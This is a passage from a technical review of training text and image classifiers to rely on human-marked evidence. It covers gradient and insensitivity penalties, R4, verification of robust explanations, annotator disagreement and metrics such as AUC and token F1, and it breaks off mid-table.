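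Heo and colleagues developed this argument for Gaussian processes, a family of random functions that can change more over a small distance when their length scale is shorter. They considered inputs with one relevant and one irrelevant feature, and functions with zero slope along the irrelevant feature at every training point. Moving the irrelevant feature by a small $\delta$ can still change the output by an amount proportional to $s\delta$, where $s$ is the average inverse squared length scale.

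Making $s$ smaller reduces this change. In practice, developers can only smooth the whole network, usually with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). This smoothing also makes the network less responsive to relevant features. The proof assumes that $\delta$ is much smaller than the distance to any training point, and the bound depends on where the input lies, so the result is more useful as an explanation than as a numerical limit.

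For robust training, which uses altered inputs, Heo and colleagues obtained an upper bound on the change:

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le 2\,C\,s\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

Here $\delta$ again moves only the irrelevant feature, $\delta_{\max}$ is the greatest distance along that feature from any input to its nearest training point, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. $C$ is the greatest distance along the irrelevant feature from any input to the nearest input where training has made the loss small. If training succeeds everywhere, $C$ is zero and the irrelevant feature has no effect, even if the function is not smooth. However, we can't tell from the theorem how small PGD or interval bounds can make $C$.

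A small network trained on two-dimensional data behaved as the theory predicts. With the gradient penalty alone, its decision boundary did not depend on the irrelevant feature near the training points but curved between them. Adding strong weight decay straightened the boundary. Training with interval bounds made it nearly straight without weight decay.

### When irrelevant features are numerous

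Random averaging can fail when many irrelevant features carry the same information. In Proposition 1 of Heo and colleagues, a linear model predicts a number $y$ from $D$ irrelevant features and one relevant feature. In the training data, each irrelevant feature equals $y$ exactly, while the relevant feature equals $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. Random averaging adds noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best prediction then weights each feature by its precision, which is one divided by its noise variance:

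$$w_{\text{irrelevant}}=\frac{1}{D+K},\qquad w_{\text{relevant}}=\frac{K}{D+K}$$

With $D=90$ and $K=10$, each irrelevant feature gets a weight of 0.01 and the relevant one gets 0.1, so the irrelevant features together have 90% of the total weight. Each is unreliable, but averaging 90 of them cancels most of the noise.

The derivation sets $\alpha$ and the variance of the added noise to 1. It assumes that the noise in different features is independent and that no set of weights is more likely than another in advance. It also fits the model only to the noisy copies, leaving out the task loss on the originals. The first row of the table gives the published result, and the other rows extend the example to other objectives, with squared error as the loss and weights that sum to one:

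| Training objective | Weight of the relevant feature | Total weight of the 90 irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies only | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Originals and noisy copies, $\alpha=1$ | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Originals and noisy copies, $\alpha=100$ | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Originals and prediction distance, $\alpha=1$ | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Originals and prediction distance, $\alpha=100$ | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Originals and worst copies, $\alpha=1$, $\kappa=1$ | 1.00 | 0 |

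Including the originals makes the problem worse, because the irrelevant features predict $y$ perfectly in them. In the task-loss version, increasing $\alpha$ can't raise the relevant weight above 0.10, since even training on the noisy copies gives the irrelevant features more weight. It can in the prediction-distance version, because that penalty keeps falling as the irrelevant weights shrink. More noise also raises the relevant weight, which would be 0.92 in the first row with a variance of 100 instead of 1.

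Training on the worst copies solves the problem in this example. Moving all 90 irrelevant features by 1 in the same direction changes the first row's prediction by 0.9, while random noise typically changes it by 0.095. PGD finds this change easily in a linear model, so the proposition shows a weakness only in random averaging. Heo and colleagues argue that the search gets harder in deep networks as the number of irrelevant features grows, but their evidence comes from experiments.

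### Experiments on images

Heo and colleagues tested these methods only on images, in three main tasks:

- **Decoy digits:** Each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a colour that revealed the label in the other. In the test images, the colour matched a different label.
- **Plants:** The network had to recognise diseased leaves without using the background. The test images had a plain background.
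- **Skin lesions:** About half of the harmless lesions had a colourful patch beside them, and the cancerous ones had none.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, and the training time on the skin images relative to ordinary training:

| Training method | Decoy digits | Plants | Skin lesions | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 2.3 |
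| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | – |
| PGD | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 4.9 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% | 2.2 |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 7.0 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% | 3.5 |

Random noise did worse than PGD and interval bounds on every task. The differences on skin lesions are less certain because the standard deviation between runs reached 7.4 points for some methods.

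The decoy digits resemble the case in Proposition 1, since every pixel in half of the image reveals the label. Combining methods helped greatly on these images, and the networks' gradients suggest why. The gradient penalty made the network less sensitive to everything, with a typical slope of only 0.0023 on the decoy half and about four times that on the digit. Interval training made the network about twenty times as sensitive to the digit as to the decoy, but it didn't fully suppress the decoy, where the typical slope was still 6.7.

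PGD's results also depend heavily on the radius. On the decoy digits, worst-group accuracy was 13.6% with a radius of 0.1, 58.6% with a radius of 4 and 42.6% with a radius of 5. Heo and colleagues chose their settings using validation images in which the colour no longer matched the label. A developer who doesn't know about a shortcut has no such images, so these results may be better than developers would get in practice.

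Interval bounds seem to work better than PGD when the changes are large. When Heo and colleagues removed the patches from harmless skin images, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with PGD and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with interval bounds. The standard deviations after removal were about 17 points, so this is weak evidence.

One experiment used a vision transformer, which relies on attention as BERT does. On the decoy digits, worst-group accuracy was 8.1% both after ordinary training and with a penalty on attention, but 37.4% with PGD. This supports constraining predictions directly instead of supervising attention, though the network was very small and the image task was artificial.

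### R4: penalising gradients over a neighbourhood

Ghitu, Piratla and Wicker (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, combined the gradient penalty with robust training. Their method, R4 (short for "robustly right for the right reasons"), adds this term to the task loss:

$$\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\epsilon}\bigl\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\bigr\rVert$$

R4 searches for the steepest slope anywhere within a distance $\epsilon$ of the training input. In the cosine example, the search would include the steep section around $u=0.25$. If the slope never exceeds 0.02 within a radius of 3, no change to the unmarked features within that radius can move the output by more than $0.02\times3=0.06$.

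On images, the R4 algorithms penalise the largest change in the gradient between the original input and an altered one, while the text versions penalise the gradients themselves. A penalty on the change alone would miss a model's reliance on unmarked features if its output is linear in them, because the gradient is then the same everywhere.

One variant uses random samples, another uses a PGD-style search, and the third uses interval bounds. The random variant needs $k$ forward and backward passes per input for $k$ samples, the search needs $2k$ for $k$ steps, and the interval variant always needs two. On images of digits with a label-revealing patch in one corner, the interval variant reached 94.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 88.1% for Heo and colleagues' combination of interval bounds and the gradient penalty. On images of skin lesions, the two methods were about equal.

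Ghitu and colleagues also found that, on the digits, the accuracy of most methods depended strongly on the amount of weight decay and hardly at all on how many images had masks. This fits the argument that gradient penalties need a smooth network. It also suggests that some of the improvement researchers attribute to the masks comes from weight decay.

### R4 on film reviews

For their text experiment, Ghitu and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews, adding the decoy "spielberg" to the start of every positive training review and "jonah" to the start of every negative one. In each test review, they inserted one of the two names at random. They used Wang and Culotta's automatic method to identify the words to ignore, so the experiment used no human rationales.

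The adversarial version of R4 takes each word to ignore in turn, tries replacing it with other words from the same list, and keeps the replacement that gives the largest gradient. It then penalises the gradient on the resulting text. This avoids vectors that match no real word. The random version makes several copies of the text with random replacements from the list and penalises the largest gradients among them.

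The table gives accuracies with standard deviations across runs, as Ghitu and colleagues reported them:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% ± 0.0 | 0.1% ± 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 71.4% ± 2.3 | 64.7% ± 19.7 |
| Gradient penalty averaged over random replacements | 74.0% ± 3.8 | 68.6% ± 25.3 |
| R4, random | 78.2% ± 3.6 | 74.0% ± 5.4 |
| R4, adversarial | 86.8% ± 2.7 | 83.0% ± 12.3 |

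The ordinary classifier averaged 50%, which is what it would get by following the planted names. All the penalties clearly helped. Adversarial R4 had a convincing lead in average accuracy, but the worst-group results varied so much between runs that its 18-point lead over the gradient penalty on that measure is uncertain.

The experiment doesn't show whether R4 is better than an insensitivity penalty on text, because no method in the comparison penalised changes in the output. Ghitu and colleagues left out the interval methods because those methods don't scale to BERT. They also didn't test random or PGD versions of Heo and colleagues' objective, or try simply deleting the listed words from every review.

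### Checking whether marked words guarantee a prediction

A small penalty during training doesn't prove that a classifier ignores unmarked words in new texts. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, developed a method that can prove this for small networks, one text at a time. They define a set of words $E$ as a robust explanation of the label $M(x)$ if

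$$M(x')=M(x)\quad\text{for every }x'\in\mathcal{B}_E(x)$$

The set $\mathcal{B}_E(x)$ contains every version of the text in which the words in $E$ stay the same and each other word's vector moves anywhere within its own box. In most of the experiments, a word's box covered the vectors of its $k$ nearest neighbours. A program called a verifier either proves that no change in this set flips the label or returns a counterexample. Interval bounds can also prove this, but when they fail, a change that flips the label may or may not exist.

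This suggests a direct test of a classifier trained with an insensitivity penalty. Researchers could take new reviews with human rationales, set $E$ to the rationale and count how often the verifier finds a proof. They could then compare that count with the counts for an ordinary classifier and for one trained on randomly chosen marks. The test covers only the predicted label, so a review would pass even if some change lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.51, a drop that the insensitivity penalty would count as large.

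La Malfa and colleagues used the method to look for similar problems, though they didn't test such a classifier. They called a decision biased if changing only certain protected words, such as a director's name, could flip it. Equivalently, every robust explanation of a biased decision includes at least one protected word. They found film reviews in which every robust explanation included a proper name.

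The method can also find the fewest words that must be added to a given set to make it a robust explanation. Suppose an annotator marked only "dull" as evidence. If "dull" guarantees a negative label only together with "Friday", the classifier is also using "Friday".

Random tests can miss these failures. Anchors, a popular explanation method, looks for a set of words that usually preserves the prediction when the other words are replaced at random. For a small network trained on film-review sentences, the words it chose preserved the prediction in 99.6% of samples on average. Yet La Malfa and colleagues found that only 12.5% of these sets were robust explanations, and that none of the sets chosen for a convolutional network were. Some counterexamples may lie at points in the boxes that match no real word, so the failure rate on actual texts could be lower.

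Verification is still far from practical for BERT, which has more than 100 million parameters. The networks in these experiments had at most about 20,000 parameters and represented each word with only five numbers. La Malfa and colleagues explained 40 texts per dataset, each with at most 100 words, and some calculations timed out. The explanations also depend on the size of the permitted changes. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the only robust explanation was the whole text once each word's vector could move by 0.1.

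Some rationales don't contain enough information to determine the correct label. Suppose annotators mark only "funny" in both "a funny film" and "the popcorn tasted funny and so did the plot". If the permitted changes can turn one review into the other, a classifier that labels both correctly must respond to the unmarked words. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, derive limits on how often selected parts of an input can be sufficient for a task, whichever explanation method selects them. Such a limit would help researchers tell whether a low pass rate reflects poor training or incomplete marks.

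A weaker test is possible for large networks. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes words that guarantee a prediction from words that preserve it with high probability when the rest of the input changes at random. If 300 independent random changes to the unmarked words all leave the label the same, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes would flip it. This test is feasible with BERT, but it could miss a rare change that flips the label.

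## What human marks include and leave out

An insensitivity penalty treats every unmarked word as irrelevant. How accurate that is depends on what the annotators were looking for, how long they kept looking, and whether anyone read the individual text.

### Four ways to make an importance set

The most direct way to collect these marks is highlighting. Annotators read a text with its label and select the words that justify the label. Zaidan and colleagues had people do this with film reviews. HateXplain has more than 15,000 training posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal, with highlights from several people on the same post. e-SNLI has about 550,000 training pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and annotators highlighted the words that explain the label.

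The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has ratings instead of highlights. It splits sentences from film reviews into nested phrases, and people rated the sentiment of every phrase. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) turned these ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2, into marks. They marked a phrase if its rating was more extreme than that of every smaller phrase inside it.

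Suppose "dull" has a rating of −1 and "very dull" has −2. The rule marks "very dull". If the whole sentence "A very dull film" also has −2, the rule leaves "A" and "film" unmarked, because "very dull" already has that rating. The rule can miss negation. If "great" has +2, "not" has 0 and "not great" has −1, the rule marks only "great". A penalty would then train the classifier to ignore "not".

Marking a vocabulary list takes much less work than marking texts because nobody has to read the texts. In *Less is More*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2020) counted the words an annotator would have to consider. A large film-review collection has about 5 million word occurrences but a vocabulary of only 124,000. With an existing sentiment dictionary, nobody has to mark words at all. But a list can't take context into account. In the negative review "this place is small and crowded but the service is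 quick", a list of sentiment words marks the praise "quick" as well as the complaint "crowded".

The remaining option is to let a model choose the marks, which removes the human work but also much of the outside information.

These methods mark very different amounts of text:

| Texts | Source of the marks | Words per text | Share marked, Carton and colleagues | Share marked, Kamp and colleagues |
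|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Highlights | 774 | 0.11 | – |
| SST | Phrase ratings | 19 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| e-SNLI | Highlights | 21 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| HateXplain | Highlights from several people | – | – | 0.19 |

The two studies split texts into tokens differently, which may explain part of the gap on SST and e-SNLI, but the choice of marking method matters more. When Huang and colleagues marked SST sentences using a list of strongly emotional words, they marked an average of 0.85 words per sentence, or about 4%. They applied no penalty to the roughly 43% of sentences that had no marked words.

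Annotators marked few words in the film reviews, partly because the instructions didn't ask them to mark all the evidence. The 89% of words they left unmarked must therefore include many opinions that they would have marked if asked.

For some labels, people have little to mark. Carton and colleagues also studied Wikipedia comments in which people had highlighted personal attacks. People marked about 35% of the words in attacking comments but fewer than 5% in harmless ones, because a comment is harmless when it contains no insult. An insensitivity penalty that swaps in random words could insert an insult into such a comment and train the classifier to keep calling it harmless. Deleting words instead avoids this problem.

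### When annotators disagree

Two people can mark the same text differently and both be right. Choi and colleagues give two possible rationales for the restaurant review, the phrase "this place is small and crowded" and the single word "crowded". Suppose a third annotator marks "small" and "crowded". Suppose also that in a linear model "crowded" adds 1.5 to the negative logit, "small" adds 0.5, "place" adds 0.3 because of a coincidence in the training data, and "quick" subtracts 0.9.

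| Which words count as marked | Marked words | Influential words that the penalty suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection: all three annotators agree | "crowded" | "small", "place", "quick" |
| Majority: at least two agree | "small", "crowded" | "place", "quick" |
| Union: at least one marked the word | "this place is small and crowded" | "quick" |

Using the intersection of the annotators' marks suppresses real evidence, and using their union lets the classifier rely on a shortcut. All three rules suppress "quick", which is good evidence for the opposite label, because annotators mark what justifies the label and leave evidence against it unmarked. Training will therefore usually penalize a classifier for weighing praise against complaints in a mixed review, even though it should weigh them.

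Kamp and colleagues trained four models on HateXplain to attend to the marked words, using either the union or the intersection of the annotators' marks. They divided each model's F1 score by the score of the same model trained without marks. The union gave a higher ratio for three models and an equal one for the fourth. For ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, the ratio was 1.22 with the union and 1.14 with the intersection. They concluded that it helps to include words on which annotators disagree.

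The evidence that the union works better is weak. The ordinary models never used the marks, yet their scores also differed between the two comparisons. For ModernBERT, they scored 0.499 in the union comparison and 0.547 in the intersection comparison. Multiplying each score by its ratio gives a final F1 of about 0.61 with the union and 0.62 with the intersection. For the other models, the final scores were about the same or slightly higher with the intersection. The union's advantage may come from chance differences between training runs.

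Disagreement between social groups is harder to resolve by voting. Suppose five people annotate a post containing a coded insult, and only the one from the targeted group recognises it. The majority and the intersection both leave the word unmarked, so the penalty trains the classifier to ignore it. The union keeps the word, but it also keeps every word that anyone marked by mistake. If a dataset contains only the combined marks, nobody can tell whether an annotator's mark was dropped. Developers need each annotator's marks and some information about the annotators to check whether a classifier ignores words that one group consistently considers important.

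### Predicting from the marked words alone

If the unmarked words were uninformative, a classifier should do just as well without them. Carton and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa on six datasets. They trained it on either full texts or marked words alone, then tested it on marked words alone. On four of the six datasets, at least one of these versions was more accurate than RoBERTa with the full text. The marks worked well for film reviews and two reading tasks, had mixed results on e-SNLI, and worked poorly on SST and the Wikipedia comments.

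Sparse marks on film reviews did better than dense marks on SST, which may seem odd. A long review probably repeats its opinion many times, while a short sentence states it once. As Carton and colleagues removed random words from the film-review rationales, the remaining words stayed nearly sufficient at first, which suggests that the rationales contain a lot of repetition. The unmarked text probably repeats the same opinions. If an annotator marks eight complaints and skips a ninth, the penalty pushes the classifier to ignore the ninth, even if the same words are marked in the next review.

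Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, ran a similar test with BERT on three reading tasks:

| Task | Accuracy with the full text | Accuracy with the marked words only |
|---|---|---|
| Checking answers about a passage (MultiRC) | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| Checking claims against Wikipedia (FEVER) | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| Relating two sentences (e-SNLI) | 89.7% | 73.9% |

On MultiRC, the unmarked sentences mostly lowered BERT's accuracy, but the marks did not help on every text. BERT answered wrongly from the marked words on 26% of the passages, and it would have answered 27% of those correctly from the full text. Carton and colleagues tried leaving such marks out of training, but this made no difference or reduced accuracy, possibly because it left fewer marks to learn from.

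BERT's training had not included texts with most of their words missing, so the researchers also trained it on both full and cut-down texts. Accuracy from the marked words then rose on all three tasks, reaching a suspiciously high level of nearly 100% on e-SNLI. The e-SNLI instructions differed by label, and people marked almost 40% of the words when the second sentence followed from the first, but only 16% when it neither followed from nor contradicted the first. BERT could therefore predict the label partly from how much text was left.

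An insensitivity penalty can leak the label in the same way. If the training copies replace every unmarked word with a blank, the classifier can predict their labels partly by counting blanks. The penalty may then be small even though the classifier makes little use of what the marked words mean. Blanking a different random share of the unmarked words each time makes counting less useful.

### What the unmarked words contribute

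Kaushik and colleagues also ran the random-word experiment on models other than the linear classifier, using two kinds of marks. For the first kind, people changed as few words as possible to reverse a review's label, and the changed words became the rationale. The second kind was the highlights that Zaidan and colleagues collected. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, when random words replaced all the marked or all the unmarked words. Longformer is a relative of BERT built for long texts.

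| Marks and classifier | Marked words replaced: films | Marked words replaced: Yelp | Unmarked words replaced: films | Unmarked words replaced: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits, linear | −11 | −28.7 | −10 | +1.5 |
| Edits, BERT | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| Highlights, linear | −11 | −16.9 | −17.3 | −14.6 |
| Highlights, Longformer | −14 | −26.4 | −17.3 | +3.9 |

Replacing the unmarked words lowered scores on film reviews by 10 to 17 points in every row, but the Yelp results are less consistent than expected from the linear classifier's results. On Yelp, the classifier did better without those words in two rows and much worse in the other two. Some of the drop in scores must come from the replacement itself, which turns most of each review into nonsense.

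On e-SNLI, replacing the marked words lowered BERT's accuracy from 91.6% to 71.9%, while replacing the unmarked words lowered it only to 85.4%. On pairs from other sources, accuracy fell by 21.3 to 31.5 points when marked words were replaced and by 2.3 to 5.5 points when unmarked words were. But Kaushik and colleagues kept only pairs with at least ten marked words. Many of these had more marked than unmarked words, so replacing the marked ones changed more of the text.

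They also used a small linear model to explain why a classifier relies on words that aren't evidence at all. In one sentiment classifier, "horror" was among the most negative words and "romance" among the most positive, although both only name a genre. Suppose the label is a number $y$ that equals the evidence $x_1$ plus noise. An irrelevant feature $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$ because both contain the same background factor, each with its own noise. Let the background factor and all the noise have variance 1. If the classifier reads $x_1$ with an error of variance $s$, the best weights are

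$$w_1=\frac{3}{3+2s},\qquad w_2=\frac{s}{3+2s}$$

With no reading error, the irrelevant feature $x_2$ gets a weight of zero. With $s=1$, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, because $x_2$ helps estimate what the classifier misread. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect understanding of language has a similar effect.

The example also shows how a penalty would affect error. With $s=1$, a model that uses both features has an average squared error of 1.60, and the best model that ignores $x_2$ has 1.67. In new data where $x_2$ is no longer connected with $x_1$, the errors are 1.76 and 1.67. Ignoring the irrelevant feature raises the error a little on familiar data and lowers it by slightly more on new data. This holds only if the unmarked feature is irrelevant, and the losses on Yelp are a reason to doubt that.

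### Sufficiency does not predict whether marks help

Collecting marks is expensive, so developers would like to know in advance whether they will help. Sufficiency, which measures how much a model's confidence drops when it sees only the marked words, seems a natural test. Kamp and colleagues expected marks with low sufficiency scores to be the most useful in training, because the model stays nearly as confident with those words alone.

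Researchers trained four models on fourteen versions of six datasets, with and without a penalty on attention. The penalty raised the average score on six to eight of the fourteen versions, depending on the model. For BERT, sufficiency and improvement were correlated in the expected direction across the six datasets (−0.49), but with so few datasets this could easily be chance. The correlation was weak or absent for the other models.

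Within datasets, the relationship often went the other way, and texts with very high sufficiency scores tended to get more accurate predictions than those with very low ones. This follows partly from the definition. Kamp and colleagues used the probability of the correct label, so a score can exceed 0.5 only if the full text gives that label a probability above 0.5. With two classes, the prediction must then be right. Similarly, a score below −0.5 guarantees a wrong prediction. These results therefore reveal little about the quality of the marks, and a small training experiment would probably be a better test.

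### Missing marks and false marks

Annotators can omit evidence or mark irrelevant words, and omitting evidence generally does more harm. Carton and colleagues showed this by corrupting the MultiRC rationales before giving them to BERT. BERT was more accurate with the marked words than with the full text until about 40% of the marked words were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant words reduced accuracy much less. On FEVER and e-SNLI, BERT needed more than 90% of the marked words to match its accuracy with the full text.

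They then trained a model to select the evidence before predicting. Their best version for MultiRC gave marked words five times the weight of unmarked ones in the selection loss, which penalized the model more for missing a marked word than for selecting an unmarked one. Together with other changes, this raised the share of marked words that the model found from 53% to 78%, and accuracy from 67.0% to 71.2%.

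Huang and colleagues designed order loss to handle missing marks. One of their SST sentences begins "Painful to watch, but" and goes on to praise the film. The word list marks "painful" and "riveting" but misses "but", "rewarded" and "accomplished". An expert gave "painful" an importance of only 0.1 and "but" 0.7. A strict penalty sets equal targets for the marked words and zero for the rest, which is badly wrong for this sentence, while order loss allows "but" some importance.

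With a small convolutional network, accuracy on SST was 84.7% without marks, 85.1% with the strict penalty and 86.2% with the order loss. The researchers also tested the penalties on the task of finding words that signal an event. They marked every word that had signalled an event at least once in the training data. Removing 30% of these marks at random eliminated nearly all the benefit of the strict penalty but little of the benefit of the order loss.

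False marks also hurt the strict penalty. With fewer than 10% extra words marked at random, it did worse than training without marks. Skipping the penalty on sentences whose marked words already had most of the gradient limited the loss to 0.6 points, even with 15% extra words. An insensitivity penalty should be less vulnerable, because a false mark only exempts a word from the penalty and never forces the classifier to use it. Developers could also protect unmarked evidence by penalising only changes in the prediction above some threshold, which would let useful words like "but" affect the prediction slightly.

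Ghitu and colleagues found the same imbalance on images. They trained R4, their penalty on gradients over a neighbourhood, with deliberately faulty masks. The images showed digits or skin lesions and contained patches that revealed the label. Enlarging the masks reduced accuracy the most, because the penalty also suppressed part of the digit or lesion. Shrinking them, which left part of the patch unpenalised, had little effect. Moving them also reduced accuracy, particularly on the skin images, where the patches were larger.

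For text, an enlarged mask corresponds to a rationale that leaves out evidence, and a shrunken mask to one that includes too much. Stronger penalties also enforce mistakes in the marks more strongly. The interval version of R4 did slightly worse than the older methods with enlarged masks, but better with the other faults.

Ghitu and colleagues recommend prioritizing the quality of masks over their number, and R4 still worked when only a fifth of the training images had them. A fifth may not be enough for text. A patch looks much the same in every image, while shortcuts in text can involve thousands of different words, and each word has to appear unmarked in at least one annotated text for the penalty to apply to it.

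All this favours marking generously, and probably using the union of annotators' marks rather than the intersection, until the marks start to include the shortcuts.

### Marks chosen by a model

Choi and colleagues start with a word list and use the classifier to adapt it to each text. They set the attention on one listed word to zero, and if the predicted probabilities hardly change, they halve that word's mark in that text. Then they train again. On a large film-review collection, a small recurrent network reached 88.1% accuracy without marks, 89.3% with the list and 90.1% with the adapted list.

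In the restaurant review, this procedure could correctly unmark "quick". But if the classifier has learned to rely on "place" instead of "crowded", the procedure could also unmark "crowded", which would remove the human mark where the classifier most needed correcting.

Saliency guided training ranks words by the classifier's own gradients instead of by human marks. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, the program makes a copy of the text and replaces each of the $k$ lowest-ranked words with the nearest earlier word that ranked high. If "dull" and "Friday" rank highest in "Dull film, seen on a Friday", the copy becomes "Dull dull dull dull dull Friday". The developer chooses $k$ for each dataset. The program ranks the words again at every training step, so early mistakes can reinforce themselves. Once the classifier has learned to ignore a word, the word's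 gradient falls, and the program is more likely to replace it next time.

The noise test suggests that words marked by attention or gradients differ from those marked by people in more than cost. When Kaushik and colleagues repeated the test with the machine-marked words, the losses no longer followed the pattern the researchers expected of real evidence.

A larger model can supply knowledge that the classifier lacks. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight language model, to score words for RoBERTa. The task is to sort short requests into dozens of categories, some of them very similar. LIME scores tend to favour words like "alarm", which don't distinguish setting an alarm from checking one. The researchers therefore include the full list of categories in the prompt. They mask random words in $n$ copies of a request,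 record the probability $p_i$ that Llama gives to the correct category for each copy, and find the word scores $a$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(z_i-a\cdot v_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert^2,\qquad z_i=-\frac{1}{\ln p_i}$$

where $v_i$ has 1 for each word left in copy $i$ and 0 for each masked word. A word scores highly if the correct category is much more likely when the word is present. The researchers combine these scores with LIME scores from Llama and integrated gradients from an ordinary RoBERTa model, then train a new RoBERTa model to match the result. The scores are continuous, so an insensitivity penalty would also need a cut-off to turn them into marks.

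With five training examples per category, the combined scores raised accuracy from 75.6% to 79.1% on general requests and from 74.0% to 78.6% on banking requests. With the full banking data, the gain was only 0.9 points. Accuracy on requests with misleading keywords rose much more, from 70.3% to 85.0%. However, the researchers chose those keywords using their own word scores, which may favour their method.

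It is also unclear how much the gains depend on the quality of the scores. Integrated gradients from the ordinary RoBERTa model, which can reflect all of that model's shortcuts, raised accuracy with five examples to 77.0% on general requests and 79.1% on banking requests. The banking result was slightly better than the one from the combined scores. The main comparisons did not include human or random marks.

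## Whether explanations come to match the marked evidence

To check whether training on human marks has worked, researchers usually compare the classifier's explanations with the marks. The result depends heavily on how they produce the explanations, particularly on whether they use the same attribution technique as in training.

### How to score agreement

Take the text "A very dull Friday film", with "very" and "dull" marked, and suppose an attribution technique gives these scores:

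| Word | A | very | dull | Friday | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The most common measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe it as the chance that a random marked word ranks above a random unmarked one. With "dull" and "very" marked and "A", "film" and "Friday" unmarked, there are six pairs to compare. Both marked words outscore "A" and "film" but not "Friday", so AUC is $4/6\approx0.67$. Random scores average 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

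Average precision is calculated by finding, for each marked word, the share of words up to and including it in the ranking that are marked, and then averaging these shares. "Dull" comes second, which gives 1/2, and "very" comes third, which gives 2/3, so the average is 0.58.

Token F1 needs a cut-off for which words count as chosen. With a cut-off of two, the chosen words are "Friday" and "dull". Half of the chosen words are marked and half of the marked words are chosen, so F1 is 0.5. A stricter measure, IoU-F1, divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either set, which gives 1/3 here. It counts a match only if this ratio is above some threshold, usually one half.

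AUC can be high on long texts even when none of the top-ranked words are marked. Suppose a 200-word review has ten marked words, and they rank eleventh to twentieth. Each one outranks 180 of the 190 unmarked words, so AUC is 0.95. Average precision is only 0.33, and token F1 for the top ten words is zero.

AUC and average precision also depend only on the order of the scores. If training reduced the score of "Friday" from 0.40 to 0.31 but left its rank the same, neither measure would change, although the classifier would rely on the word less.

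### Scoring a classifier with its guided technique

The guided technique is the attribution technique that the training penalty uses. If the penalty pushes attention towards the marked words, better agreement between attention and the marks on new texts shows that the network has learned where people tend to mark, but not that its predictions depend on those words.

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained one of BERT's attention heads to match the marks in HateXplain, then used that head's weights as the explanation. Token F1 between the explanation and the marks was 0.12 without this training and 0.65 with it. However, removing the explanation's highest-scoring words affected the prediction slightly less than removing those picked by attention in an ordinary BERT classifier (comprehensiveness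 of 0.42 versus 0.45).

The gap was wider on Portuguese comments. The trained attention had a token F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for LIME on an ordinary classifier, but its comprehensiveness was 0.45, compared with 0.91 for LIME. The classifiers and the explanation techniques both differ, so the training may not account for the whole gap.

A fairer test is to explain the same two classifiers with a second technique. Eilertsen and colleagues compared a recurrent network with and without an attention penalty based on the marks. With the penalty, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is close to average precision, rose from 0.643 to 0.841 for attention, but only from 0.650 to 0.685 for LIME.

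A guided technique may score well without human marks. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, repeated Eilertsen and colleagues' training with randomly sampled tokens in place of the majority marks. On HateXplain, IoU-F1 was higher with random tokens (0.557) than with the marks (0.539). This comes from a single random seed, and the marks did better on the other results. With random tokens, AUPRC fell from 0.753 to 0.681, and IoU-F1 on Portuguese comments fell from 0.716 to 0.373.

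### Guided and non-guided techniques compared

Ferreira and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. They trained BigBird-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa for long texts, on 6,920 film-review sentences from SST, and averaged every result over 15 random seeds. The penalty was the mean absolute difference between the word scores and the marks. They guided one of three techniques in each classifier:

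- attention in the top layer, averaged over its heads
- attention rollout across all the layers
- input × gradient, the usual gradient-based word score

Two more techniques, ALTI and DecompX, were used only for analysis. ALTI measures how much each token contributes to the output of every attention layer, using the vectors as well as the attention weights, and then combines the layers. DecompX splits each vector in the network into one part per input token and carries these parts through all the layers. These two techniques identified influential words best in deletion tests on the ordinary classifier, so their results should be given more weight.

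The table gives AUC (multiplied by 100) on SST development sentences, with the guided technique in bold. The last column gives classification F1 on SST test sentences.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | Classification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 |
| Joint, attention | **78.6** | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 |
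| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | **28.7** | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 94.1 |
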